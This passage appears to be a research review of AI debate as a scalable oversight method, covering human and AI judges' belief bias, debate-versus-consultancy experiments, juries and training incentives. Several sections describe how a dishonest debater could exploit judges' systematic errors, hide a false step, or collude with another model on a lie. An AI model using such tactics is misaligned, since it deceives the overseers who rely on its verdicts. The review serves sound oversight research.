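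David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students solved this problem alone, while 75% of groups of five or six did. If each member had a 9% chance of being right, only about four groups in ten would include someone who could solve the problem alone and explain the answer to the others. The rest of the improvement has to come from the discussion, though the numbers are rough because the study had only 32 individuals and 20 groups.

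This is good evidence that argument can help people find the truth, and it answers the sceptics who have only studied people reasoning alone. But the card problem has an answer that almost everyone can see is right once somebody explains it, and many disputed questions don't. That may be why group discussion did not make Carro and colleagues' judges more accurate. Mercier and Sperber's listeners are also less demanding when they agree with the speaker, as the students in Plymouth were when they accepted invalid arguments for things they already believed. In a group that shares an opinion, nobody has a motive to find flaws in the arguments for it, so the group needs a member who disagrees or, as in AI debate, an opponent whose job is to attack those arguments.

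### Language models as judges

Language models learn from text in which true statements outnumber absurd ones, so one might expect them to show belief bias. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested several models on syllogisms, the card problem and a simpler inference task. Like people, the models reasoned more accurately when the content supported the logically correct answer, and they tended to call syllogisms valid when the conclusions were believable.

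Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside the models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. The researchers found that the directions for "valid" and "plausible" were closely aligned. Pushing a model's internal state towards "plausible" made it more likely to judge an argument valid, and the effect of content was larger in models where the two directions were closer. The researchers could also reduce the bias by making the two directions less aligned, which nobody can do with a human judge.

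The models in the 2024 work are several generations old, and current ones are much better at short logic problems, so those results are weak evidence of how large the bias is today. Errors on syllogisms are also the easiest to fix, because a program can check whether a syllogism is valid. It is harder to tell whether a model judging a long debate about medicine or economics favors the familiar answer from the start. AI judges need to be tested for this bias just as people do, and adding more copies of one model won't help if they all share it.

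### What to expect of a judge

A debate judge usually has to choose between two arguments for opposite conclusions, and she will find one conclusion more believable. Trippas and colleagues estimated how belief affects separate verdicts on arguments. If belief has the same effect on a choice between two arguments, their estimates roughly imply that she prefers the valid argument about 86% of the time when its conclusion is the more believable one, but only about 60% of the time when the invalid argument has the more believable conclusion. The 73% average doesn't show how she does when she starts out wrong, which is when she most needs the debate. Designers should therefore record what judges believe before the debate and report the two cases separately.

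Telling judges to be logical is unlikely to eliminate belief bias. In Evans and colleagues' third experiment, belief still affected students' answers even though the instructions told them twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed. The first experiment in *Debiasing by instruction* found that belief bias persisted despite extra emphasis on logical necessity, although an earlier experiment had reported otherwise. In *An investigation into belief biases in reasoning* (1986), a longer explanation of what necessity means didn't stop belief from having more effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones.

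Changing what the judge has to decide looks more promising. If she rules on one narrow step that she has no opinion about, her prior beliefs are less likely to sway her. Protocols that split an argument into small claims already do this, though for other reasons. Splitting won't help, however, if a dishonest debater puts the false step in a claim that the judge already believes. Asking her to restate the premises before she rules might also help, since the students who mentioned both premises did much better, but this is an untested guess.

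An argument's logic can also affect how believable people find its conclusion. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, people who had to judge only whether a conclusion was believable were more likely to say yes when the argument for it was valid. They were also more likely to say yes when the argument only had surface features that made it look valid. A debater trained to win could learn to exploit this by giving invalid arguments those features.

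A panel of judges only partly solves the problem. If prior belief leaves each of three independent judges with a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right just 35% of the time. Adding judges helps when they start from different beliefs, so that their mistakes don't all favour the same side. The designer can't count on finding judges without prior beliefs, and wouldn't want them, because a judge who knew nothing about the world would have no reason to doubt a false premise.

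## Whether AI debate corrects judges who start out wrong

Few experiments on AI debate have recorded what judges believed beforehand. Two that did can show how often debate corrects judges who start out wrong and misleads those who start out right.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims from a set of 121 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. In a debate, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question both. In a consultancy, there was only one copy. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

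| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. The advantage was 15 points among mainstream judges and just under 5 among sceptics, but chance alone would produce a gap that large between the groups about one time in five. Debate raised accuracy by 7 points in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that mainstream judges benefited most. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

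The sceptics were also right about 62% of the claims before they heard any arguments. For example, someone who doubts that masks work will accept that cloth masks are inferior, which is true. A sceptical outlook is therefore a poor predictor of whether a judge starts out wrong about a particular claim.

### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose topics where a false general belief tends to lead to wrong specific answers. For example, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably think it only researched them. In the debate about this, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

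The experiment covered ten topics, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes, with ten pairs of statements on each. No specialist checked the statements. About half of the 507 participants held the false general belief about their topic. Each person judged one pair of statements, then either read a debate with three short turns per side or questioned a single adviser.

Among the 92 people who judged the same statements before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a consultancy instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise with debate is unlikely to be chance, but it probably overstates the usual effect, because this group started unusually low. The other four groups in the experiment started between 50% and 52%. The final score alone could more easily be chance, since 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time.

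Another 232 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Including them gives a better estimate, with accuracy among all 324 people rising from 48.5% to 58.6%. The gain is 10 points instead of 16, but the larger sample makes the final score much harder to explain as guessing. The debate and consultancy groups now start less than three points apart, and the debate group finishes ten points ahead, the same advantage that Rahman and colleagues found. Chance could explain the difference in this experiment alone because the consultancy group is small, so the agreement between two quite different studies is important.

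Debate raised accuracy from 28% to 44% among people who held the false general belief, and from 65% to 70% among those who held the true one. It helped the first group more, but they were still wrong more often than right.

### Mistakes corrected and right answers lost

Someone who answers by tossing a coin, and then tosses it again, will correct half of her mistakes and lose half of her right answers. So the share of mistakes that judges correct means little without the share of right answers they give up. Both can be worked out from the published figures:

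| Study and procedure | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either study. It did better overall because far fewer judges abandoned a right answer. In the consultancies on unfamiliar science, judges switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, as the coin-tosser does.

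In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges changed a wrong answer 75% of the time when the adviser was right, and changed a right answer 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong. These results suggest that an honest adviser corrects more mistakes than a debate does, because in a debate the dishonest side gives a mistaken judge reasons to stay mistaken. But a judge who can't tell whether her adviser is honest also needs protection from bad advice, and an opposing debater provides some.

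Confident mistakes were the hardest to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were wrong but less than 40% confident corrected themselves 62% of the time. Those who were more than 70% confident did so 33% of the time after a debate and 42% of the time after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. In debates about science fiction stories, Michael and colleagues found that 29% of the judges' mistakes they classified involved a dishonest debater playing to the judge's false intuition.

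Judges' confidence after a debate helps an overseer judge which verdicts to trust. In the experiment on unfamiliar science, just over a quarter of the answers came from people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, and 75% of those answers were right. An overseer could act only on those answers and leave the rest undecided, much as Bowman suggested, but one in four would still be wrong. Confidence is less useful after a consultancy, which raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly.

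### Related questions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to a related question. They had 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then judge a different pair on the same topic. After the debate about the supersonic ban, for instance, a reader might judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

These people were right 50.6% of the time about the original pair before the debate and 58.4% of the time about the new pair afterwards. The group that answered about the statements they had read about had almost the same final score, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that corrections carry over. The evidence is weak because, given the margin of error, the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 13 to 15 points either way, and the 58.4% could be the result of guessing.

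The experiment also made it fairly easy for corrections to carry over. The rules required each debater to argue from either the true or the false general belief, so a debate about the 1970s ban was largely about whether supersonic aircraft existed. A judge convinced by that debate already had most of the answer to the next question. The result provides little evidence about whether a judge who has learned one fact from a debate will reason better about others.

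People who held the true general belief did not benefit. They were right 73% of the time before the debate and 71% afterwards, while those with the false belief rose from 31% to 48%.

### AI models as judges

Rahman and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, giving it personas based on human participants' age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics. With a persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. The researchers also tested AI judges on claims about climate change, to check that their findings weren't specific to COVID-19.

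The personas improved accuracy, but they didn't make the model judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with them on 66% of claims with a persona and 68% without one. A model that was right 78% of the time and a person who was right 70% of the time would agree on about 61% even if their mistakes were unrelated. This experiment is therefore poor evidence of how debate affects people with those beliefs.

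Carro and colleagues tested AI judges with and without a general belief assigned in their instructions. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% → 85% | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
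| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

When the judges were assigned no belief, only GPT-5.2 improved by more than chance would explain. These models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate could add little. When the judges were assigned a false belief, debate led two models to correct some of their mistakes, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further from the truth. Consultancy, by contrast, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 11% to 21% when the assigned belief was false, and lowered it from 92% to 75% when the belief was true.

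However, being assigned a false belief is different from being mistaken. The judge was instructed to answer from a given point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false answer may have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view, rather than failing to see which side was right.

Smaller models were sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. Across both orders, debate lowered the accuracy of all three small models tested, with Gemma-3-4B's accuracy falling from 72% to 48%.

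An AI judge can also overlook a correct refutation. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on a logic test in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge had made its own logical error, often after the debater on the correct side had identified the flaw in the opponent's argument.

### Juries

A majority vote can correct judges' mistakes only if the judges are wrong about different questions. If seven judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 71% of the time, but if all seven are wrong about the same 40% of questions, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

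Carro and colleagues estimated how voting would affect people's accuracy by sorting 216 of their participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the highest figure for people in the experiment.

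Most of that rise came from the debate rather than the voting. Individuals who read a debate ended up at 58.6%. The vote added about four points, and weighting it by confidence added about three more, a difference of two of the 72 groups. Independent judges who were each right 58.6% of the time would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, so the simple vote did roughly what the theory predicts. Groups whose members mostly held the false general belief rose only from 19% to 44%, even with weighted votes.

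Voting still improved accuracy more than group discussion after the debate, which left people's accuracy almost unchanged. Adding two AI judges to the discussion didn't clearly help either. The accuracy of people who discussed the debate with them rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance.

Panels of AI judges gained even less. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a simple vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted one, and both changes could be chance. Panels of seven did not improve significantly either. In half of the panels, most of the copies had the false belief in their instructions, and those copies made the same mistakes. When two copies out of three had the false belief, the simple majority was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate.

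Weighting votes by confidence is also riskier with these AI judges than with people. More confident people were more often right, but the AI judges' confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted their assigned belief than on whether it was correct. A judge with a false belief was therefore more confident when it answered incorrectly.

Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did become more accurate after discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%. The debate had first lowered their accuracy from 61.3%, so the net gain was three points. Judges in the minority were more likely to give in when they were wrong than when they were right, whereas the reverse was true in panels of identical models. This fits the idea that juries need different judges. But the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the result. Nobody tested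 a simple vote among these judges.

### When debaters look for shared mistakes

In these experiments, the debaters argued for statements the researchers had chosen. A debater trained to win could instead look for claims that judges get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

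The earlier example of a circuit with a million gates shows how much difference diversity could make. A judge who misjudges 1,000 gates gives Alice 1,000 places to hide a false step. Suppose three judges each misjudge 1,000 gates, chosen independently at random. A majority will then be wrong about roughly three gates, which may still be enough for Alice, since she needs only one. With seven such judges, the chance that a majority is wrong about even one gate is only about 1 in 30,000. But if all seven misjudge the same 1,000 gates, Alice still has 1,000 places to hide a false step.

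Real judges will be somewhere in between, because people read the same newspapers and AI developers train their models on much of the same text. The experiments so far don't show how a jury would fare against a debater that searched for errors the jurors share.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a way to handle mistakes that judges share. It assumes that people answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly, and lets Bob choose a rule for rejecting questions that they would get wrong. A frozen copy of Bob applies the rule. Developers reset the copy after every question, so it can't adjust its answers to what it has heard. The rule would also have to reject only a few questions, or a dishonest Bob could reject every question whose answer went against him.

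This method assumes that people rarely err on the questions that come up, but nobody has shown this. Even after reading a debate, people with a false general belief were wrong about 56% of the statements on unfamiliar science. The assumption is more plausible for the narrow questions left at the end of a long debate, but neither of these studies tested such questions.

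## Whether AI debate helps judges who know less than the debaters

A judge with no false beliefs about a question may still know too little to answer it. Since 2022, researchers have tested AI debate with such judges, either by hiding information from them or by choosing judges less able than the debaters.

### Early experiments with hidden stories

The experiments from before 2025 are dated, because they used far weaker models than today's. Most of them used questions from QuALITY, a reading test about long stories. On its hard questions, most people with 45 seconds to search the story chose a wrong answer, but everyone with unlimited time chose the right one.

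In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested two short debate formats on hard QuALITY questions, with people as debaters and judges. Each debater had one turn in the first experiment and two in the second. Kenton and colleagues, who reviewed this work in 2024, report that neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Elasky and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the text.

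In 2023, Michael and colleagues didn't let the judge read the story, so she depended on the debaters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. If she stayed at 50–50, she scored −1. If she was 90% confident, she scored −0.15 when she was right and −3.32 when she was wrong, so exaggerating her confidence would lower her expected score.

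Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debate transcripts were only 68% as long and used 61% as much quoted text. The remaining errors in debates also looked easier to fix. In 46% of them, the honest debater had missed an important argument or passage that a better debater might have found. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a more skilful consultant would probably do more often. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate did no better than consultancy. The comparison using human debaters and consultants was also imperfect, because the consultancies began four months after the debates, though the judges' extra practice by then should have favoured consultancy if anything.

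*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same reading test. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges who couldn't read the story chose the correct answer from two options.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
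|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between an AI judge with no help and one with the full text. The human figures come from 21 judges, chosen from the 30 the researchers trained because they agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This pattern may explain GPT-4's poor results in 2023. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 didn't yet argue well enough, or that their instructions failed to bring out its ability.

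### What a quotation can settle

Hiding the text lets the researchers control what the judge doesn't know, but it also makes the evidence unusually easy for her to evaluate. If the question is whether a ship's captain knew that the engine was faulty, the honest debater can quote the sentence in which the mechanic warns him. Software confirms that the sentence is in the story, and the judge needs no special ability to understand it.

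A debater with better reasoning can seldom support it with evidence like this. Bowman's example is a chemistry question about how many distinct isomers (molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements) a reaction produces. A chemist might see that one step of the reaction rules out half the candidates, but can't prove it by quoting the question. If the other debater denies it, the judge needs to know enough chemistry to decide who is right.

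That question comes from GPQA, a test that Bowman's colleagues built to create a real gap in expertise. People with doctoral-level training wrote it, and scientists from other fields do badly on it even after searching the web for half an hour.

In Khan and colleagues' additional tests, judges seem to have benefited mostly from the quotations. As Kenton and colleagues point out, judges did better with the debaters' quotations alone than with the quotations and the arguments together, and extra rounds of debate didn't help. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding the right passage, which a good search tool might also do. Finding passages would still help someone overseeing an AI system that has read a million company emails, but the result is much weaker evidence that debate would help when the system has the same documents as its overseer and understands them better.

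### When the judge sees everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four AI judges, one of which was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and the other three weaker models, on 128 questions from each of nine tests. Three of the tests came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

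When the judges could not see the article, debate made three of the four more accurate than they were unaided. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest. All four were more accurate when they could read the article than when they relied on two strong debaters.

The benefit mostly disappeared in the five text-only tests without hidden material. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, but chance alone would produce a margin that large about 4% of the time. With four judges tested, that one result is weak evidence of a benefit. The ninth test, which included images, showed no clear difference.

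Debate nevertheless beat consultancy on every kind of task. The two findings are compatible because bad advice can leave a judge worse off than no advice. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on her own. A strong adviser raises this to 90% when he argues for the right answer and lowers it to 35% when he argues for the wrong one. He argues for each half the time, so she averages 62.5%. A debate that leaves her at 70% therefore beats consultancy by 7.5 points, even though she does no better than she would alone.

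Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judge models were less able to judge debates because developers train models far more often to answer questions. If so, the experiment understates how much debate can help judges. But developers had also trained the debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers, and more skilled liars could mislead judges more often. Some mistakes had little to do with either kind of training. Of 12 debates about common misconceptions in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer, six had ambiguous questions, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

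### As the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how results change with the size of the gap in ability between debaters and judges. They rated 13 models using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general ability score, based on a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate scores for judging and debating.

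On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating judges when they acted as debaters. Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' scores to stay level because a more capable liar also faces a more capable opponent. On the fourth set, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, general ability made little difference in either role. Each set had only 20 questions, so modest effects would be hard to detect. If the pattern holds for stronger models, improving the judge may matter more than restraining the debaters.

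Engels and colleagues then used their fitted curves to estimate how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next. The estimated chance of success generally falls as the total gap in strength widens. At a gap of 400 points, it is 51.7% for debate and 9% to 14% for three other games, such as spotting a flaw that another model has hidden in a program.

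Debate's lead in this comparison means very little. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, but random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models they tested were only 274 points apart.

### Debate as a source of rewards

A developer could use the judge's verdict as a reward label, which marks an answer as right or wrong so that training can reinforce the right ones. The judge's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of these labels. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also studied debates in which one model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. When that model argued alone, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led judges to reject many more of its wrong answers, but also some of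 its right ones.

An invented example shows why this trade-off can be worthwhile. Of 1,000 answers, 840 are right and 160 are wrong. A judge who accepts 90% of each group rewards 144 wrong answers, and 77% of her verdicts are correct. With an opponent's help, she accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy falls to 75%, but she rewards only 80 wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues consider rewarding a wrong answer more harmful than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

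In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate as a way to produce such labels. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge with access to the problem and the solution then decided whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

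The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 75% accurate, but her macro-F1 is only 43% because she catches no errors.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
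| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that judges in the successful pairings had checked the solution themselves in at least 91% of debates. In the failed pairings, adding a critic reduced such checking from 61–82% of verdicts to 16–53%, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic had said.

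Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges gave the same verdict with rebuttals as without them 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, a second independent defender of a solution didn't close the gap, even though it used as much computing power as the critic.

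However, the successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so they would have done about as well by copying its opinion. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a well-informed second opinion helps judges than that a contest does, and it doesn't show how they would cope with a critic that lied. Elasky and colleagues sensibly advise developers to check beforehand that the critic outscores the judge, but this requires questions with known answers. They also tested only five pairings, which is too few to separate the critic's advantage from general differences in ability.

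### Looking for the disputed point together

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the contest with a method based on human mediation. Two AI systems that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Two doctors who recommend different doses, for instance, might discover that they disagree only about whether the patient's kidneys are healthy, which a test can settle. After discussing the crux, each system either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue for up to five turns, and then a weaker judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

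Jiang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on 620 expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. They used two pairs of models and two weak judges, and compared the joint search with several alternatives.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both models advise the judge separately | 57.0% |
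| Joint search for the crux | 62.1% |
| Always using the stronger model's original answer | 64.6% |

Accuracy was 30 points higher with debate, but the judge also saw which two answers the models had chosen, one of which was always right. On average, the judge did no better with the arguments than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between those two answers.

The joint search beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its advantage depended heavily on the models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it scored 67.6%, higher than the stronger model's 64.9%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, lower than the 59.3% judges scored when the two models advised them separately. With the second pair, the joint search was about 6 points better than debate for the weakest judges but about 3 points worse for stronger ones.

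The judge had almost no influence on the outcome of a joint search. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the verdicts that Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. That is fine if the models are trying to find the truth, as Jiang and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that dishonest models would defeat either procedure. Two models that agreed on a lie would have deceived this judge almost every time. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding debaters jointly because of this danger.

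### Why the results differ

The table sets the studies side by side. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study has two rows because it tested both kinds of gap.

| Study | Task | What the judge lacked | Judge | Baseline | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Reading | Familiarity with the story | People | No debate | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Reading | The story | People | Consultancy | 84% against 74% with human debaters, no difference with GPT-4 |
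| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Reading | The story | People and AI models | No help | 88% against 60% for people, 76% against 48% for AI models |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Questions about an article | The article | Four AI models | No help | Better for three judges |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge | Ability, except when judging itself | Four AI models | No help | Better for one judge, worse for two, unclear for one |
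| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Reading, logic and factual questions | Ability, and any source text | 13 AI models | Judges of different ability | More capable judges did better on three of four question sets |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Programming and logic | Ability | Five AI models | One model defending its solution | Better in three of five pairings |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | Expert-level questions | Ability | Two weak AI models | Joint search for the crux | 49.2% against 62.1% |

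Debate helped judges a lot when the story was hidden from them, but results on other tasks were mixed. The type of gap between debaters and judges explains much of this difference. Kenton and colleagues found both patterns with the same debaters and judges, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation.

A judge also has to be weak enough to need the debaters but strong enough to use what they say. Gemma 7B was probably too weak, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from debaters that were copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before their verdict didn't help and often made them less accurate, whereas Elasky and colleagues' best judges did check solutions for themselves. These findings may be compatible, since independent checking presumably helps only judges who are reasonably good at it. But even capable judges don't always benefit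 from debate. When Carro and colleagues tested five capable AI judges with no assigned belief, debate clearly improved only one.

How helpful debate looks also depends on the baseline. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, it looks very helpful compared with the judge alone, but no better than picking one of the two answers at random.

The studies also differ in whether anyone was trying to mislead the judge. Michael and colleagues told one debater to defend a wrong answer, as did Khan and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues' models defended answers they had reached themselves, and Elasky and colleagues' critics could say whatever they thought of a solution. Cooperation and second opinions have an obvious advantage when everyone is sincere. An opponent is most valuable when one side may be lying, but none of these studies compared debate with a joint search in that situation.

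## Whether training AI systems to win debates makes them truthful

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's verdicts didn't change the debaters, but in training they do. Kenton and colleagues use the verdict directly as the reward, and software then adjusts the system to make winning kinds of argument more often. After thousands of debates, the system argues in whatever way has won, honest or not. A judge who was accurate at the start may become less accurate as the debaters adapt to her mistakes. Elasky and colleagues tested reward labels without training a model on them, so their results can't show whether such training makes a model truthful.

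### When honesty pays

Suppose a debater scores one point for winning and zero for losing. Alice and Bob can each defend either of two answers. When they defend different answers, the judge sides with the true one 60% of the time, and when they defend the same answer, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows Alice's average score.

| | Bob defends the truth | Bob defends the falsehood |
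|---|---|---|
| Alice defends the truth | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Alice defends the falsehood | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Defending the truth raises Alice's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If training finds the best strategy, both will defend the truth every time, even though their judge is right only 60% of the time. Defending the truth is also the best strategy with a judge who is right 51% of the time, but it is much harder to learn. Telling a 51% chance of winning from an even one takes about 10,000 debates, compared with about 100 for a 60% chance.

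Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect a judge's random errors to average out over the course of training, and worry only about systematic ones. Suppose the judge sides with the truth 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions but only 20% of the time on the rest, so that she is right 60% of the time overall. A debater that can recognise the second kind of question does best to defend the falsehood there, since doing so beats an honest opponent 80% of the time. Training would then produce a system that answers a fifth of all questions wrongly. A debater that can't tell the two kinds apart does best to be honest on all of them, so a more capable debater may be less honest with the same judge.

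Judges do make errors of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 62% of judgements favoured the debater whose case used a cognitive bias.

Debaters' incentive to be honest also depends on whether they can choose what to defend. Suppose Bob's only job is to criticise Alice's solution, and he wins if the judge rejects it. If the solution is right and he admits it, he will probably lose. If he objects anyway, he might still convince the judge one time in ten, so his reward favours honesty only when Alice is wrong.

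### Training debaters on assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave early evidence that training debaters can help a judge. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts in earlier debates. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side at the end of the debate. They didn't tell the debater which answers were right.

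Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers instead trained consultants, who argued without an opponent, the judge believed them about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. This extends a finding by Khan and colleagues, who did not further train their debaters, that more persuasive debaters help AI judges and more persuasive consultants don't.

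Two stronger versions of consultancy help to explain debate's advantage. The figures are averages over the course of training.

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of debate's nine extra points come from hearing a case for both answers and comparing them. The judge was just as accurate after debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, so refutation seems to have added little. Arnesen and colleagues suggest the last two points may come from training against an opponent. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultants quoted fewer and mostly repeated themselves. The versions of the debater that did well with this judge also did well with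 a different one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned what worked on one judge.

However, these debaters couldn't choose their answers, and they practised defending false answers as often as true ones. The experiment therefore shows that training can make debates more informative, but not that it makes a system more truthful.

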